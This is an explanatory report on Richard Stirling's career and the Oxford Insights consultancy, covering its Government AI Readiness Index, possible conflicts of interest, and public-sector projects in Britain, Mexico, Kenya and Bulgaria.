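# Richard Stirling and the Oxford Insights consultancy

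## Who is Richard Stirling, and how did Oxford Insights begin?

Richard Stirling is a former British civil servant and open-data adviser who co-founded Oxford Insights, a private consultancy that is not part of the University of Oxford. The firm is paid to advise governments and other public bodies on digital services, data and artificial intelligence, to build digital services, and to evaluate whether programmes and services achieved their aims. It is best known for the Government AI Readiness Index, a recurring ranking of governments by how well prepared they are to use AI for public benefit.

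### Stirling's career before the firm

The main account of Stirling's working life is *Richard Stirling*, a short undated profile from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. The profile lists an event on AI and diplomacy in January 2019. It looks like a biography that a speaker supplies to the organisers, so its claims about what he led are best read as his own, and they have no outside support.

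By this account, Stirling worked at HM Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, and in two small teams at the centre of government. The Prime Minister's Strategy Unit worked on long-term policy, and the Implementation Unit checked whether departments were carrying out ministers' decisions. He also worked directly for Francis Maude, now Lord Maude, who ran a programme of efficiency and reform across Whitehall as Minister for the Cabinet Office from 2010 to 2015. The profile gives no dates or job titles for these posts. The work, much like an outside consultant's, was to examine and try to improve what other parts of government did, and none of the posts involved running a frontline service.

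Two policies from his time in government are most relevant to the later firm. One is open data, which anyone may use, reuse and share. Here it mostly means data that governments publish, such as spending records or transport timetables. Ministers at the time wanted departments to release much more of it, partly so that citizens could hold officials to account and partly so that companies could build products on it. According to ITIF, Stirling "led the design and implementation" of the British policy. Maude was the responsible minister, and many officials and campaigners contributed, so "led" presumably refers to a role within the civil service.

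The other policy is the What Works Network, a group of centres that collect evidence on which public policies succeed, in fields such as education and policing, and share it with decision-makers. The profile credits Stirling with leading its creation too, and links both projects to a "passion for evidence-based decision making". The network's work is similar to evaluating a single programme, but covers public policy more broadly, and evaluation is now one of the three services Oxford Insights sells.

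He moved from government to the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit founded in 2012 by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt. Stirling was its International Director. He designed its membership programme for companies and then led its advisory practice for four years. According to ITIF, he advised governments including those of the United Kingdom, Malaysia, Shanghai, Singapore and Tanzania on how to use their data to promote economic growth and innovation. Over his career, he also advised governments on subjects other than open data, including identity policy and the taxation of peer-to-peer exchanges, in which people trade directly with one another.

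Of his earlier jobs, the one at the Institute was most like his work at Oxford Insights, because he was already advising governments, several of them far from Britain, on a technology whose value to them depended on how well they organised themselves to use it. Outside the Institute, he was Lead Steward of the International Open Data Charter, a set of principles on publishing data that governments can adopt, and a board member of Open North, a Canadian non-profit that works on data and technology in the public interest.

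Oxford Insights presents this kind of background as its main selling point. In October 2026, its homepage, *We make technology work for the public good*, offered clients new thinking on technology and leadership and "experience getting things done in government".

### Founding, ownership and leadership

ITIF calls Stirling the firm's co-founder, and the other founder appears to be Emma Martinho-Truswell, also listed as Emma Truswell. The profile leaves her out, as a speaker's biography might, which makes the firm look more like one man's project than it seems to have been.

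The founding date of Oxford Insights is somewhat uncertain. Motherbase's *Oxford Insights*, an entry in a commercial company database, gives 2017. The entry also lists an event involving the firm on 28 February of that year, so if both details are right, the firm was active within two months of its founding. A start in late 2016 would fit almost as well. Stirling's career is consistent with either date, since four years at an institute founded in 2012 could not have ended before 2016. A database of this kind is weak evidence for a founding date, though nothing here contradicts it by more than a few months.

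It is unconfirmed which registered company trades as Oxford Insights. ADS Group, the trade body for Britain's aerospace, defence, security and space industries, lists the firm under professional services in its entry *Oxford Insights*, but gives no company number. The firm's past and present ownership is unconfirmed for the same reason.

Stirling's current role, and whether someone else now runs Oxford Insights, are also unconfirmed. ITIF's profile lists him as chief executive, but the latest date on it is January 2019, so it is good evidence for that period and very little for 2026.

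Motherbase estimated that Oxford Insights had a staff of 24 in about 2024 and placed it in a band of 11 to 50 employees. That estimate may well be out of date, because articles the firm lists for 2026 suggest it has probably hired since. They include one from June about how it recruits, one from 29 September headed "Nine months in: growth, the OI Way, and a big welcome", and one from late October headed "Over a month in: discovering the OI way".

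### The stated mission

Oxford Insights now describes its mission as "We make technology work for the public good." It says it helps governments increase the impact of their public services by changing how those services are delivered, "through empowering teams and harnessing technology".

The Motherbase entry gives two descriptions of the firm. One, probably the older, says the firm advises "organisations" on the "strategic, cultural and leadership opportunities" that come from digital transformation and AI. The current one says it works with governments to improve public services, and refers to "technology" rather than AI. If this order is right, the firm has narrowed its clientele and widened its range of tools, and it now builds services as well as advising on them.

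The ADS Group listing falls somewhere between the two. It describes the firm as helping governments meet their "strategic and operational goals", and lists AI, digital transformation and digital strategy as specialities, with a strong interest in human-centred design, which means designing a service around the people who will use it. A profile on the careers site Escape the City has a lighter version: "We help you harness technology for public good". Neither page is dated, so it is unclear how the wording developed.

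The idea of making citizens' lives better through new technology appears in several of these texts, including the homepage, so the change is more in emphasis than in purpose. "The public good" is too broad a phrase to check against a record, but evidence could support or undermine the underlying claim that governments get more out of their public services with the firm's help.

### The Government AI Readiness Index

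The index assesses how ready each government is to use AI for the benefit of its public. Readiness means having the policies, skills, data, infrastructure and rules needed to use AI well. A visible part of it is often a national AI strategy, a government's published plan for developing, using and regulating AI.

The first edition of the index appeared in 2017 and compared the members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The 2025 edition covers 195 governments and uses 69 indicators, grouped into six pillars. A high score means that a government has favourable conditions for using AI, not that its services have improved as a result. In August 2026 Oxford Insights published its reasons for inviting governments to submit evidence to the index, and acknowledged in a heading that an index "only measures what it can see".

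## Who hires Oxford Insights, and for what?

Most of Oxford Insights' clients are public bodies, and the firm sells them three services, which it calls strategy, delivery and evaluation. Strategy is advice on a decision the client has yet to make. For example, Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, hired the firm to compare how far UK regulators had adopted AI, which might inform Ofgem's own plans. Delivery means building a digital service, such as the platform the firm designed for the Department of Health and Social Care to report on the prevention of gambling-related harms. Evaluation includes the firm's study of a programme run by the Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that wants governments to publish what they buy and from whom.

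ADS Group also lists user research among the firm's services. This involves interviewing and observing the people who will use a service, which helps in designing it and judging whether it worked.

### The clients

In late October 2026 the homepage of Oxford Insights displayed ten case studies, nine of them with a named client.

| Type of client | Client | Project | AI in the title? |
|---|---|---|---|
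| British department | DHSC | Compass, to help the NHS buy medical technology | No |
| British department | DHSC | Reporting platform on preventing gambling-related harms | No |
| British department | Ministry of Justice | Connecting people with bail accommodation | No |
| British regulator | Ofgem | Comparing AI adoption across UK regulators | Yes |
| Other British body | Sport England | Data and AI Lab | Yes |
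| Other British body | Liverpool Civic Data Cooperative | Valuing its data linkage work | No |
| Foreign government | Ministry of e-Government, Bulgaria | Finding uses for data spaces | No |
| Foreign government and international organisation | Government of Kenya and the United Nations Development Programme | Building AI capacity among public servants | Yes |
| Non-profit | Open Contracting Partnership | Evaluating its open contracting programme | No |
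| None named | None named | Company Analysis Tool, to find risks in public contracts | Yes |

The firm chose these projects to attract more work, so they are a poor guide to its income or success rate, but they give some idea of its range. Six of the ten had a British client, and only four have AI in their titles. Some of the others may also use AI, but the firm, best known for an AI ranking, seems to do a good deal of ordinary digital and data work.

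Some of the firm's British projects don't have AI in their titles. It worked on connecting people with bail accommodation for the Ministry of Justice, to reduce pressure on prisons. It also estimated the value of data linkage, which means joining up records that different services hold, for the Liverpool Civic Data Cooperative.

The firm's relationship with the Open Contracting Partnership goes beyond the evaluation. Kendall and Brouwer (2025) wrote *How Datanomix.pro is using AI to fight fraud and misconduct in Kazakhstan* for the non-profit's website as members of the Oxford Insights team, in a series about AI and public procurement. Consultants often do several jobs for one client, but an evaluator who hopes for more work from the organisation being evaluated has a reason to be kind to it, and a reader of the evaluation would want to know about the other work.

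### Compass: helping the NHS buy medical technology

Compass is a digital service to help the NHS choose medical technology (medtech). It has the fullest public record of any of the British projects, but that record doesn't make clear what Oxford Insights did. Digital Health's *DHSC to roll out value-based procurement for MedTech* (2025) put spending on medtech at around £10 billion a year and reported that the NHS had bought it mainly on cost rather than effectiveness.

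The NHS had no consistent, central way to compare products. DHSC (2025) told bidders that useful evidence existed but was fragmented and hard to use, so NHS staff repeated work and missed valuable products. Suppliers kept submitting the same data in different formats.

British government teams usually build digital services in phases. They research the problem in discovery, test prototypes in alpha, and build a working version and try it with real users in beta. The discovery phase for Compass ran from December 2024 to March 2025. DHSC and its outside partners consulted 38 users, including procurement teams, clinicians and suppliers, and concluded that a digital service could help.

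DHSC then advertised the alpha in June 2025, with a budget of up to £650,000 for four months' work. The main idea was "passporting", in which a supplier would submit information about a product once and NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, could reuse it in later purchases. Buyers could also see what other trusts and national bodies had found out about a product.

The brief gives a fair picture of what a delivery contract involves. The contractor had to run the project in short cycles with daily meetings and weekly progress reports, test its prototypes on users, and record its decisions so that another team could take over. It also had to explain how it would pass on its skills to civil servants who might have little experience of working this way. Technical competence counted for half the marks and price for a fifth. DHSC received 26 applications and planned to evaluate six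 suppliers.

Another company, Register Dynamics, won the contract. BidsFactory's *DHSC* (2025), a copy of the official award notice from November 2025, gives its value as £575,232. Oxford Insights may have been a subcontractor or worked on a different phase. The discovery phase is a reasonable guess, because DHSC later described the outside partners in the alpha phase as new. The firm's role and fee are unconfirmed, so the £575,232 can't be treated as its income.

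The alpha ran until March 2026. In December 2025, BIVDA, the trade association for Britain's diagnostics industry, passed on DHSC's request for suppliers to take part in research sessions. By the end of the alpha, the design had changed considerably. It gave less prominence to a single store of validated product data, and Compass would instead have a directory of products showing which trusts had bought each one, what documents they had chosen to share, and how to contact them. DHSC described this approach in its tender for the next phase, reproduced in Stotles' *DHSC* (2026), and reported strong user demand for better sharing between trusts.

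This was a sensible use of an alpha, since changing a prototype is much cheaper than changing a national service. But such a directory depends on trusts being willing to share their documents and on buyers having time to ring each other. The Government Digital Service, which assesses such projects, recommended moving to a beta, provided that the team dealt with the amber-rated problems within three months. DHSC offered up to £1,416,666 before tax for the beta, over one year with a possible six-month extension. Bids were due by 21 April 2026, and work was to start by July.

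Compass was still a prototype when DHSC advertised the beta, so it had not yet changed what hospitals bought. Even once it is running, its effect may be hard to isolate, because DHSC is also changing how hospitals buy. The department planned for 13 trusts to pilot an approach that gives more weight to a product's overall value. In June 2026, it published *Value based procurement national standard guidance for medical technology*, which gives buyers a standard set of questions and scoring criteria. This guidance may contribute as much as Compass to any improvement in the products hospitals choose.

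Neither tender's summary of the work mentions AI. Compass is ordinary digital work, and its main difficulties are incomplete evidence and getting busy people to share what they know.

### Projects that involve AI

The Company Analysis Tool uses AI much more directly. Butterfly Data, a data science firm in Cardiff, developed it with Oxford Insights, and the two published a white paper about it in early 2025. According to Business News Wales' *Data Firm Unveils AI-driven Tool to Support Public Procurement Teams* (2025), the tool uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots like ChatGPT, to help procurement staff detect warning signs.

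Kendall and Brouwer cite a European Commission estimate that corruption costs the EU's member states around €120 billion a year. Procurement fraud can take the form of a specification that only one company could meet, a conflict of interest among the people judging the bids, or a secret agreement between bidders. An official might need to compare many documents to notice any of these, and language models are good at processing large amounts of text.

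Butterfly Data's *AI*, an article on corruption in public procurement, describes the tool as looking for patterns in procurement data that suggest fraud. It then gives each procurement an overall "trustworthiness score", so that non-specialists can understand the result quickly. The score could mislead an official who does not look at the reasons behind it, and an honest company could lose a contract because of a mistaken warning. The tool should be judged mainly by how many of its warnings are justified and how many bad contracts it misses. There is no public evidence that it has prevented a fraud or changed the award of a contract.

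This is also the only one of the ten projects for which Oxford Insights names no client. The two firms may have developed the tool to show what was possible and attract buyers, rather than for a public body that had commissioned it.

Sport England, which funds grassroots sport, is a named client. Oxford Insights says a Data and AI Lab "transformed" the organisation's data culture, roughly how its staff think about and use data. In July 2026 the firm published an article about the Lab with "embracing scepticism" in its title, so some of the staff presumably had doubts. Neither the article nor Sport England's *Position statement on the use of Artificial Intelligence* establishes that the Lab changed how the staff worked. In the statement, Sport England confirms that it uses AI as a business tool. It also advises grant applicants on using AI, which it thinks can save time and help people with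 access needs but carries risks.

Ofgem's comparison has even less outside support, though other regulators were interested in the same subject. The DRCF, a forum of the British regulators for competition, financial conduct, information rights and communications, published its own account of how its four members were using generative AI (DRCF, 2026). Ofgem is not a member, and the account is separate from the firm's work for Ofgem. The effect of that work on Ofgem's decisions is unconfirmed, as are the firm's fees for all three of these AI projects.

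### Ranking governments while advising them

Oxford Insights ranks governments in its index and also sells them advice. Kenya and Bulgaria have been clients, and the firm ranks almost every other national government that could hire it. This creates a possible conflict of interest, although there is no evidence that the firm has changed a score to please a client or win a contract.

A conflict of interest could arise without any dishonesty. The firm might be reluctant to give a low score to a government it hopes to work for. A low score could also bring the firm business. Oxford Insights (2019) warned in an early edition of the index that countries in the Global South could be left behind, and that unequal use of AI could widen global inequality. The warning may well be right, but it also gives a low-ranked government a reason to pay for help.

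A subtler problem is that the firm's advice could raise a client's score. If it helps a government write a national AI strategy, and the index gives points for having one, the government's rank may rise before any public service has improved. Even if the scoring were entirely fair, the firm would have both set the criteria and helped a client meet them.

At least one Oxford Insights employee has worked on both the firm's AI readiness ranking and its bids for contracts. Rahim was leading on bid writing and partnerships when he summarised the 2021 edition for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in *Government AI Readiness 2021 Index* (2022). *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues, 2023) lists him as both an author and the editor. This overlap is unsurprising at a firm with perhaps two dozen employees at the time, and he may have changed jobs between the two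 publications, but it suggests that the firm did not strictly separate the people who produced the ranking from those who sought contracts.

It is also unclear who funds the index. *Data Critique*, an analysis hosted by the University of California, Los Angeles, points out that the 2024 report names no funders or sponsors. The firm may pay for the index itself, as many consultancies pay for research that brings them attention. *Data Critique* also calls Oxford Insights "a research institution", which shows how easily a reader of the index could miss that its publisher sells advice to governments.

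Published criticism of AI rankings has focused more on their influence and accuracy than on who pays the firm. Chatham House (2023), a London think tank, argued that readiness is an ambiguous concept that indexes can only estimate from inconsistent, indirect measures. It named the Oxford Insights index in that discussion. It also observed that many states had made rising in the rankings a policy goal, and that some indexes encouraged governments to think of AI as a race.

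*Are We Ready for AI?*, a technical note from the Inter-American Development Bank, compared seven leading indexes and found average correlations of only 33 to 47%, where 100% would mean perfect agreement. If the indexes all measured the same thing well, they should agree more closely. The note attributes the disagreement to unclear definitions, missing and outdated data, and too little attention to local circumstances, among other problems. It warns that governments might "invest for the index" instead of making the changes they really need. That danger is greater when the publisher of a ranking also sells advice, because a government that mostly wants a better rank is likely to turn to that publisher for help.

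The firm has some safeguards. Many of the index's figures come from outside bodies such as the United Nations and the World Economic Forum, which leaves the firm little room to favour anyone. It has more room in the parts its own staff research. The 2023 report named its authors, disclosed minor corrections to a version from two weeks earlier, and carried a licence that allows anyone to share and adapt it. These practices make mistakes easier to find, but they do not show which of the ranked governments have been paying clients.

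In August 2026 the firm invited governments to submit evidence, which is a reasonable answer to the complaint about missing data. A government may have a good programme that it has never described online, or has described only in a language the researchers do not read.

The invitation does less to address the conflict of interest, and could make it worse. Governments with plenty of staff, or with a consultant who knows what raises a government's score, will find it easier to put together a persuasive submission. Much depends on how carefully the firm checks the material and whether it applies the same standard to clients and non-clients. The firm could deal with much of the problem by publishing, with each edition, a list of the ranked governments that had recently paid it and what they paid for.

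The same question may soon come up for cities. In October 2026 the firm proposed a City AI Readiness Index in a press release, *Cities Integrating AI Into Public Services With No Common Framework* (2026), and based the proposal on a new study of Abu Dhabi. The study's funder is unconfirmed. If Abu Dhabi paid for it, the firm would have modelled the ranking on a client that would presumably appear in it.

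## What has the firm done for governments abroad?

Oxford Insights' best-documented foreign project is a 2018 report, *Towards an AI Strategy in Mexico*, which it wrote with the Mexican organisation C Minds within about two years of the firm's founding. The report was about AI policy, whereas Stirling's earlier advice to governments was mainly about open data. The firm has since worked in Kenya and Bulgaria, and has twice evaluated a programme that ran in more than a dozen countries.

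### The Mexico report

Zapata and Gomez-Mont give the longest account of the project, in an article they wrote during the COVID-19 pandemic for Apolitical, a website for public servants. Gomez-Mont was chief executive of C Minds, so the praise for the report comes partly from one of its producers. They say the Mexican and British governments jointly commissioned it through the UK's Prosperity Fund, which supported economic development in middle-income countries. Malta Business Weekly names only the British Embassy in Mexico as the client. Both versions could be true if the embassy handled the contract, and the British government was a client in both. The fee is unconfirmed.

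The two organisations reviewed AI policies in other countries, assessed the opportunities in Mexico, and summarised the views of more than 80 Mexican experts on AI. Consulting experts is a sensible way to find out what they think a country lacks, but it is less good at showing what the public wants. People who work on AI also have an interest in the field getting more money and attention.

How the partners divided the work is unconfirmed. They may have split it according to their strengths, since C Minds presumably had the better contacts in Mexico and Oxford Insights had already ranked Mexico's government in the first edition of its index.

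The project's most striking estimate is that 19% of all jobs in Mexico, or 9.8 million, could be exposed to automation over the following 15 years, until about 2033. These figures imply a total of about 52 million jobs, roughly the number of people working in Mexico at the time, so the estimate seems to include informal workers such as street vendors. Its method is unconfirmed, but forecasters usually make such estimates by judging which tasks a machine could do, then counting the people whose jobs consist largely of those tasks. A small change in those judgements can move the result by millions. A job "exposed" to automation may also change without disappearing. The estimate dates from 2018 or earlier, before language models could write a competent letter or computer program, so it is a poor guide to the risk now.

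The recommendations came under five headings. *Mexico AI Strategy*, a summary by the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub, a research centre at George Washington University, lists the recommendations in some detail. The table compares the main ones with the closest steps that Zapata and Gomez-Mont credit to the Mexican government.

| Area | Main recommendations | Closest step by the government |
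|---|---|---|
| Government and public services | A steering group on AI, and an Office for AI to help departments carry out the strategy | A sub-commission on AI, led by the Office of the President |
| Research | A national AI research centre, closer ties between universities and industry, reform of intellectual property law | A plan for the telecommunications industry's chamber to document how industry used AI and what it needed |
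| Skills | AI training and certificates for civil servants, computational learning in schools, more master's and doctoral programmes | None reported |
| Data | Continued support for open data, datasets that represent Mexico, updated privacy law | None reported |
| Ethics and regulation | An AI ethics council, and competition law that takes account of the value of data | General principles for AI, and a tool for assessing the risks of autonomous systems in government |

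Much of this would have suited almost any middle-income country in 2018. The call for datasets that represent Mexico was more specific and probably more useful, because a system trained mainly on foreign data may work badly for Mexican patients or with Mexican Spanish. The partners also proposed a "data sandbox" to help researchers and companies share data more easily.

### Was the report Mexico's AI strategy?

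Zapata and Gomez-Mont say that the report laid the foundation for Mexico's AI strategy, which the Office of the President launched in March 2018, but Malta Business Weekly dates the report's publication to June. The most likely explanation is that officials had the findings some months before the public did. One of the strategy's five actions was to open the report's medium- and long-term recommendations to public consultation, which officials could hardly have promised without having seen them.

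The report was advice from two outside organisations, and Malta Business Weekly calls it a white paper with recommendations for developing a strategy. The government's own plan was the March document. The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub seems to be mistaken in treating the report as the national strategy.

That plan was fairly modest. Besides the sub-commission, the study of industry and the consultation, the government meant to promote Mexico's leadership on AI in international forums such as the OECD and the G20, and to work with others towards an official national AI policy that could outlast a change of administration. Even the people who wrote the strategy therefore seem to have expected the real policy to come later. It is unclear whether the consultation took place. The Hub's answer on whether the government consulted the public is "No", but the Hub confuses the two documents,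 which makes that answer less reliable.

### What happened after the election

The administration changed almost immediately after the report, following the 2018 national elections. According to Zapata and Gomez-Mont, the new government had different priorities and much of the official digital work halted. Nobody has traced this to any fault in the report.

A coalition outside government, IA2030Mx, lasted longer. The outgoing government had launched it with partners from industry, universities and civil society, following the report's recommendations, and it grew from 10 institutions to more than 110. In late 2019 the coalition began to draw up proposals for a national strategy in six working groups, which C Minds chaired. Five of the groups covered much the same subjects as the five headings of the 2018 report, and the sixth covered Mexicans abroad. This overlap is the clearest sign that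 the report still influenced people after the government had moved on. But the coalition could only make recommendations, and the credit for keeping it going belongs mainly to its Mexican members.

A later blog post from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, described efforts to develop a national strategy as stalled. It cited Mexico's fall in the Oxford Insights index, from 22nd in 2018 to 68th, as evidence that other countries were overtaking it. This comparison is probably misleading. If the 22nd place comes from the index's first edition, which ranked only the 35 countries then in the OECD, Mexico was in the lower half. A rank of 68th among more than 190 governments would put it in the upper half. Mexico may well have fallen behind other countries, but the two ranks cannot show that, and they give no sign that the firm favoured a country it had advised.

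By the mid-2020s, Mexicans were revisiting many of the same issues. In July 2024, UNESCO presented a new AI readiness assessment in the Senate after consulting more than 250 people (UNESCO, 2024). Its main partner was the National Alliance for Artificial Intelligence, which Senator Alejandra Lagunes had promoted. The alliance proposed its own agenda for 2024 to 2030, which the OECD lists among Mexico's AI initiatives. Another proposal was to create a Mexican Agency for the Development of Artificial Intelligence. The International Science Council (2025) noted that this proposal still had to pass through further legislative stages and that the next steps included formulating a national AI strategy. The proposed agency resembles the Office for AI in the 2018 report, although no one has shown that one led to the other.

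In September 2025, according to Mexico Business News, Eruviel Ávila, a member of the lower house, was still asking the industrial confederation CONCAMIN to help lawmakers shape a legal framework for AI. The British government has also stayed involved through its embassy, which worked with the Open Data Institute, Stirling's former employer, on a separate study of how Britain and Mexico govern AI and data. In January 2026 the embassy held a meeting on AI standards, technical education and control over data. *United Kingdom, Mexico Set Path for AI and Data Sovereignty* (Valverde, 2026) describes the meeting as a way to connect British technology firms with Mexican businesses. It is unconfirmed whether Mexico has since adopted a full national strategy or a general AI law.

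### Kenya: training public servants

The firm's two clients in Kenya, the government and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), have a large programme to train public servants in AI. The firm's project was probably part of it, but its exact role, dates and fee are unconfirmed.

The government launched the programme with UNDP and Microsoft in December 2024. According to UNDP's *Kenya Validates Training Blueprint For Its Public Service*, the partners then developed a curriculum and held a workshop to validate it. The training takes place at a new centre within the Kenya School of Government in Nairobi. UNDP's *Africa Center of Competence for Digital and Artificial Intelligence Skilling* describes a hub that draws on experience in Bangladesh and will eventually serve other African countries.

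The project aims to train 100,000 Kenyan public servants in AI skills. Its board first met on 11 August, apparently in 2025, according to We Are Tech Africa's *Kenya to Train 100,000 Public Servants in AI Skills to Modernize Government*. *AI, AI, AI!*, from Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy, invites public servants from every sector to enrol, so the project has started offering courses.

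The number of people who have finished the training is unconfirmed, as is any effect on public services. Attendance will be easy to count, but a better test would be whether, say, a licensing office processes applications faster or makes fewer mistakes after its staff take the course. The partners would need to measure the office's performance before the training to make that comparison.

### Bulgaria: finding uses for data spaces

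A data space is an arrangement that lets organisations share data securely, under common rules and in common formats. In agriculture, for example, farmers, machinery makers and public agencies might each keep their own records and let the others use some of them on agreed terms. The European Union plans 14 common data spaces, in fields that include health, energy and finance.

The firm's project for Bulgaria's Ministry of e-Government closely matches part of a programme that the World Bank announced in May 2024 (World Bank, 2024). Over 19 months, to about the end of 2025, the Bank's experts were to assess the quality and availability of the government's data, recommend a national data strategy, and study whether data spaces were feasible in important sectors. The firm may have carried out some of that study, but it names the ministry, not the Bank, as its client, so it may have had a separate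 contract.

Bulgaria asked for the Bank's help and agreed to reimburse its costs, which is the usual arrangement for this kind of advice in middle- and high-income countries. Some of the money may have come from the EU, since the Bulgarian government lists activities with almost the same purpose on its EU funds website. The firm's fee and method are unconfirmed.

There has been some progress since, and in May 2026 Bulgaria's government was consulting the public on a data governance strategy for 2026 to 2030. An association of geographic information specialists welcomed the strategy in a comment in the Council of Ministers' *Коментари към обществена консултация Стратегия за управление на данните в Република България* (2026). The strategy may draw partly on the Bank's recommendations, but no one has traced any part of it to Oxford Insights or confirmed whether any data space has opened as a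 result of the firm's work.

### Evaluating the Open Contracting Partnership

The firm's evaluations of the Open Contracting Partnership are better evidence of the quality of its work, because its methods and some awkward findings are public. The programme encouraged officials, companies, journalists and campaigners to use the contract data that governments published. From late 2017, the BHP Foundation, a charity funded by the mining company BHP, paid for the programme, which focused on countries rich in natural resources.

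The Open Contracting Partnership (2020) said it had hired Oxford Insights halfway through as "an independent voice" to assess its progress. Stirling and five others wrote the resulting report. *Translating resource revenues into effective services & infrastructure* (Petheram, George and colleagues, 2020) describes more than 50 interviews conducted between March and August 2020, all remote because of the pandemic. The researchers studied 11 national and city governments, chosen with the client, and later sent interviewees summaries of their drafts to correct. They acknowledged that they had reached very few people from private companies, a significant gap in a study of public contracts.

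The client defined "impact" strictly, as a measurable improvement in services, value for money, integrity or competition because of open contracting. By that definition it had identified two, both in Colombia. Bogotá had used contract data to redesign how it bought school meals, after which the number of suppliers rose from 12 to 55 and the city saved 10 to 15%. Nationally, among public bodies that used a particular online procurement system, the average number of bidders per open tender rose by 21% between 2018 and 2019, and the share of contracts awarded without competition fell from 77% to 71%.

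Petheram and colleagues then reported that the Partnership had not been directly involved in the school meals reform. Interviewees gave all the credit to Colombia's procurement agency and Bogotá's education department. The evaluators still counted the reform as one of the programme's two impacts, on the grounds that it showed what open contracting could do. That is generous, though they deserve credit for reporting a fact their client might have preferred to omit. They considered analysing procurement figures themselves but decided that this would probably duplicate the work of the client's own analysts, so the evidence for impact came largely from the organisation they were evaluating.

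Oxford Insights summarised its final evaluation in the Open Contracting Partnership's *Evaluating OCP’s work to turn natural resource revenues into effective public infrastructure* (2023). By then the partnership had documented seven impacts, compared with the five envisaged in its grant agreement. Two were in Colombia, and the others were in Chile, Ecuador, Indonesia, Buenos Aires and the Mexican state of Nuevo León. The firm also found that the partnership had acted on earlier advice, for instance by working more with regional and local governments.

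The firm thought the demand for measurable impact might lead the Open Contracting Partnership to neglect places where reform would take longer, and suggested more recognition for intermediate steps. It also recommended more help for campaigners and journalists outside capital cities. The Partnership planned to use the recommendations in its next strategy. The two organisations have worked together on other research. The Partnership's *Research* page lists a study of whether 12 governments had kept promises to be more open about their contracts and about who really owned the companies that won them. The governments had made these promises in return for emergency pandemic finance from the International Monetary Fund.

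### From vision to reality

On 3 June 2026 Oxford Insights published "From vision to reality: five lessons from advising governments on AI". The title describes the main difficulty in Mexico well, and Zapata and Gomez-Mont had drawn five lessons of their own from that case. They advised governments to start by assessing where they stand, form partnerships across sectors, involve other branches and levels of government, keep human rights and shared benefits central, and secure both public and private money.

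Assessment is the least effective part of the advice for getting things done. Mexico was assessed in 2018 and again in 2024, and it was still discussing a national strategy after the second assessment. Partnerships did better, since IA2030Mx outlasted the government that launched it.

Involving more of the state is difficult. In 2020 Petheram and colleagues recommended that the Open Contracting Partnership plan specifically for changes of government, so that new ministers would not reverse its reforms. In 2023 the firm's final evaluation still listed political change and staff turnover among the main barriers, along with poor data and officials' lack of time for the work. Kenya's programme may be better protected because it belongs to an established school for civil servants, which should outlast the next election.

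The need for long-term funding also came up in the final evaluation. Most of the Partnership's local partners wanted its support to continue beyond the next strategy period, and Oxford Insights recommended helping them find other funders.

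## What do Stirling and his firm publish and argue about AI, besides the index?

Besides the index, Oxford Insights publishes research reports, assessment tools and short articles. Several of its 2026 articles were about international AI policy. Stirling's own views are harder to establish than his firm's interests because the firm's homepage lists articles by title and date but not by author, so his colleagues may have written any of them.

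### Early work on corruption and diplomacy

Stirling appears to have co-written the firm's 2019 report on big data, open data and AI as anti-corruption tools. The subject links his earlier career in open data with the firm's later work on public contracts, including the Company Analysis Tool.

When a government publishes its contracts as open data, journalists and losing bidders can check who won them and at what price. Big data methods combine large sets of records, and might check the winning companies against a company register to find one that belongs to an official's relative. AI can look for less obvious patterns, such as supposedly competing bids worded so similarly that the same person probably wrote them.

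None of this helps much unless someone acts on it, as public agencies did in Bogotá's school meals reform. Corrupt officials may control the records or decide which cases to investigate. An AI system trained on past prosecutions may also learn mainly how careless offenders behave, because the careful ones weren't caught.

Also in 2019, Stirling took part in an event called "The Impact of AI on Diplomacy and International Relations". According to the event description on his ITIF profile, people had debated AI's social, economic and security effects at length, but had paid little sustained attention to how AI might change relations between countries or diplomats' work. What Stirling said there is unconfirmed.

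The description now seems dated. Governments negotiate with each other about AI, and the firm's recent articles reflect that.

### What Stirling thinks governments should do

The best lead on Stirling's more recent views is *What It Takes to Be AI Ready Government*, an undated Astana Times interview from a visit to Almaty, Kazakhstan's largest city. It covers what makes a government ready for AI, the role of data, and the risks. The newspaper calls him the firm's chief executive, and the interview seems to date from the mid-2020s, so he was probably still running Oxford Insights several years after the ITIF profile.

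Stirling worked on open data policy and the What Works Network, so he presumably advises governments to put their data in order and to test whether a new system has improved anything. But this is an inference from his jobs, and he may have changed his mind about some of it.

It is also unconfirmed whether Stirling has a settled view on catastrophic risks from AI, or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Advisers to governments more often deal with risks such as a leak of personal data, or a benefits system that wrongly turns people away. Someone interested in those risks could hold almost any opinion about the larger ones.

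CADE's *Oxford's Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released* reports that the main lesson of the firm's latest index is that governance matters more than technology alone. It identifies governance capacity, data foundations and skills as the main differences between countries.

It is plausible that governance matters more than technology, but the index is weak evidence for it. Policy capacity and governance are two of the index's six pillars, so a well-governed country scores higher partly by definition. The firm would need a separate measure of results, such as how many public services had become faster or more accurate with AI, to test whether governance predicts those results better than computing power does.

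### Tools for governments and cities

The Trustworthy AI Self Assessment is for policymakers who want to know how ready their government is to use AI in a trustworthy way. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of technology projects for public benefit, dates the tool to 2024 and lists English as its only language (*Trustworthy AI Self Assessment Tool*, 2024). That may limit its use in some places where the firm has worked, such as Mexico and Bulgaria.

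A self-assessment, like the evidence that governments can now submit to the index, draws on what officials know and outside researchers may miss. But someone in a digital ministry may know little about the software the police use, and may not want to report that the ministry's own rules are being ignored. As an inexpensive check, people in several departments could answer separately and then compare their answers. Their disagreements might be more informative than the overall result.

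Even an honest, well-informed answer would describe only the government's preparations, and a well-prepared government can still buy a bad system. Finding out whether a particular system is trustworthy requires testing it, for instance by checking whether it makes more mistakes about some groups of people than others.

World Privacy Forum's *New Report* warns more broadly about AI governance tools, which are the checklists, frameworks and methods used to measure and reduce AI's risks. It found that tools in use across most regions of the world could create new problems or false confidence unless someone also evaluated the tools themselves. The finding is not specific to the Oxford Insights tool, but that tool needs evaluating too. The firm sells evaluation, so it is well placed to study whether governments that completed the assessment went on to change anything, but no such study is known.

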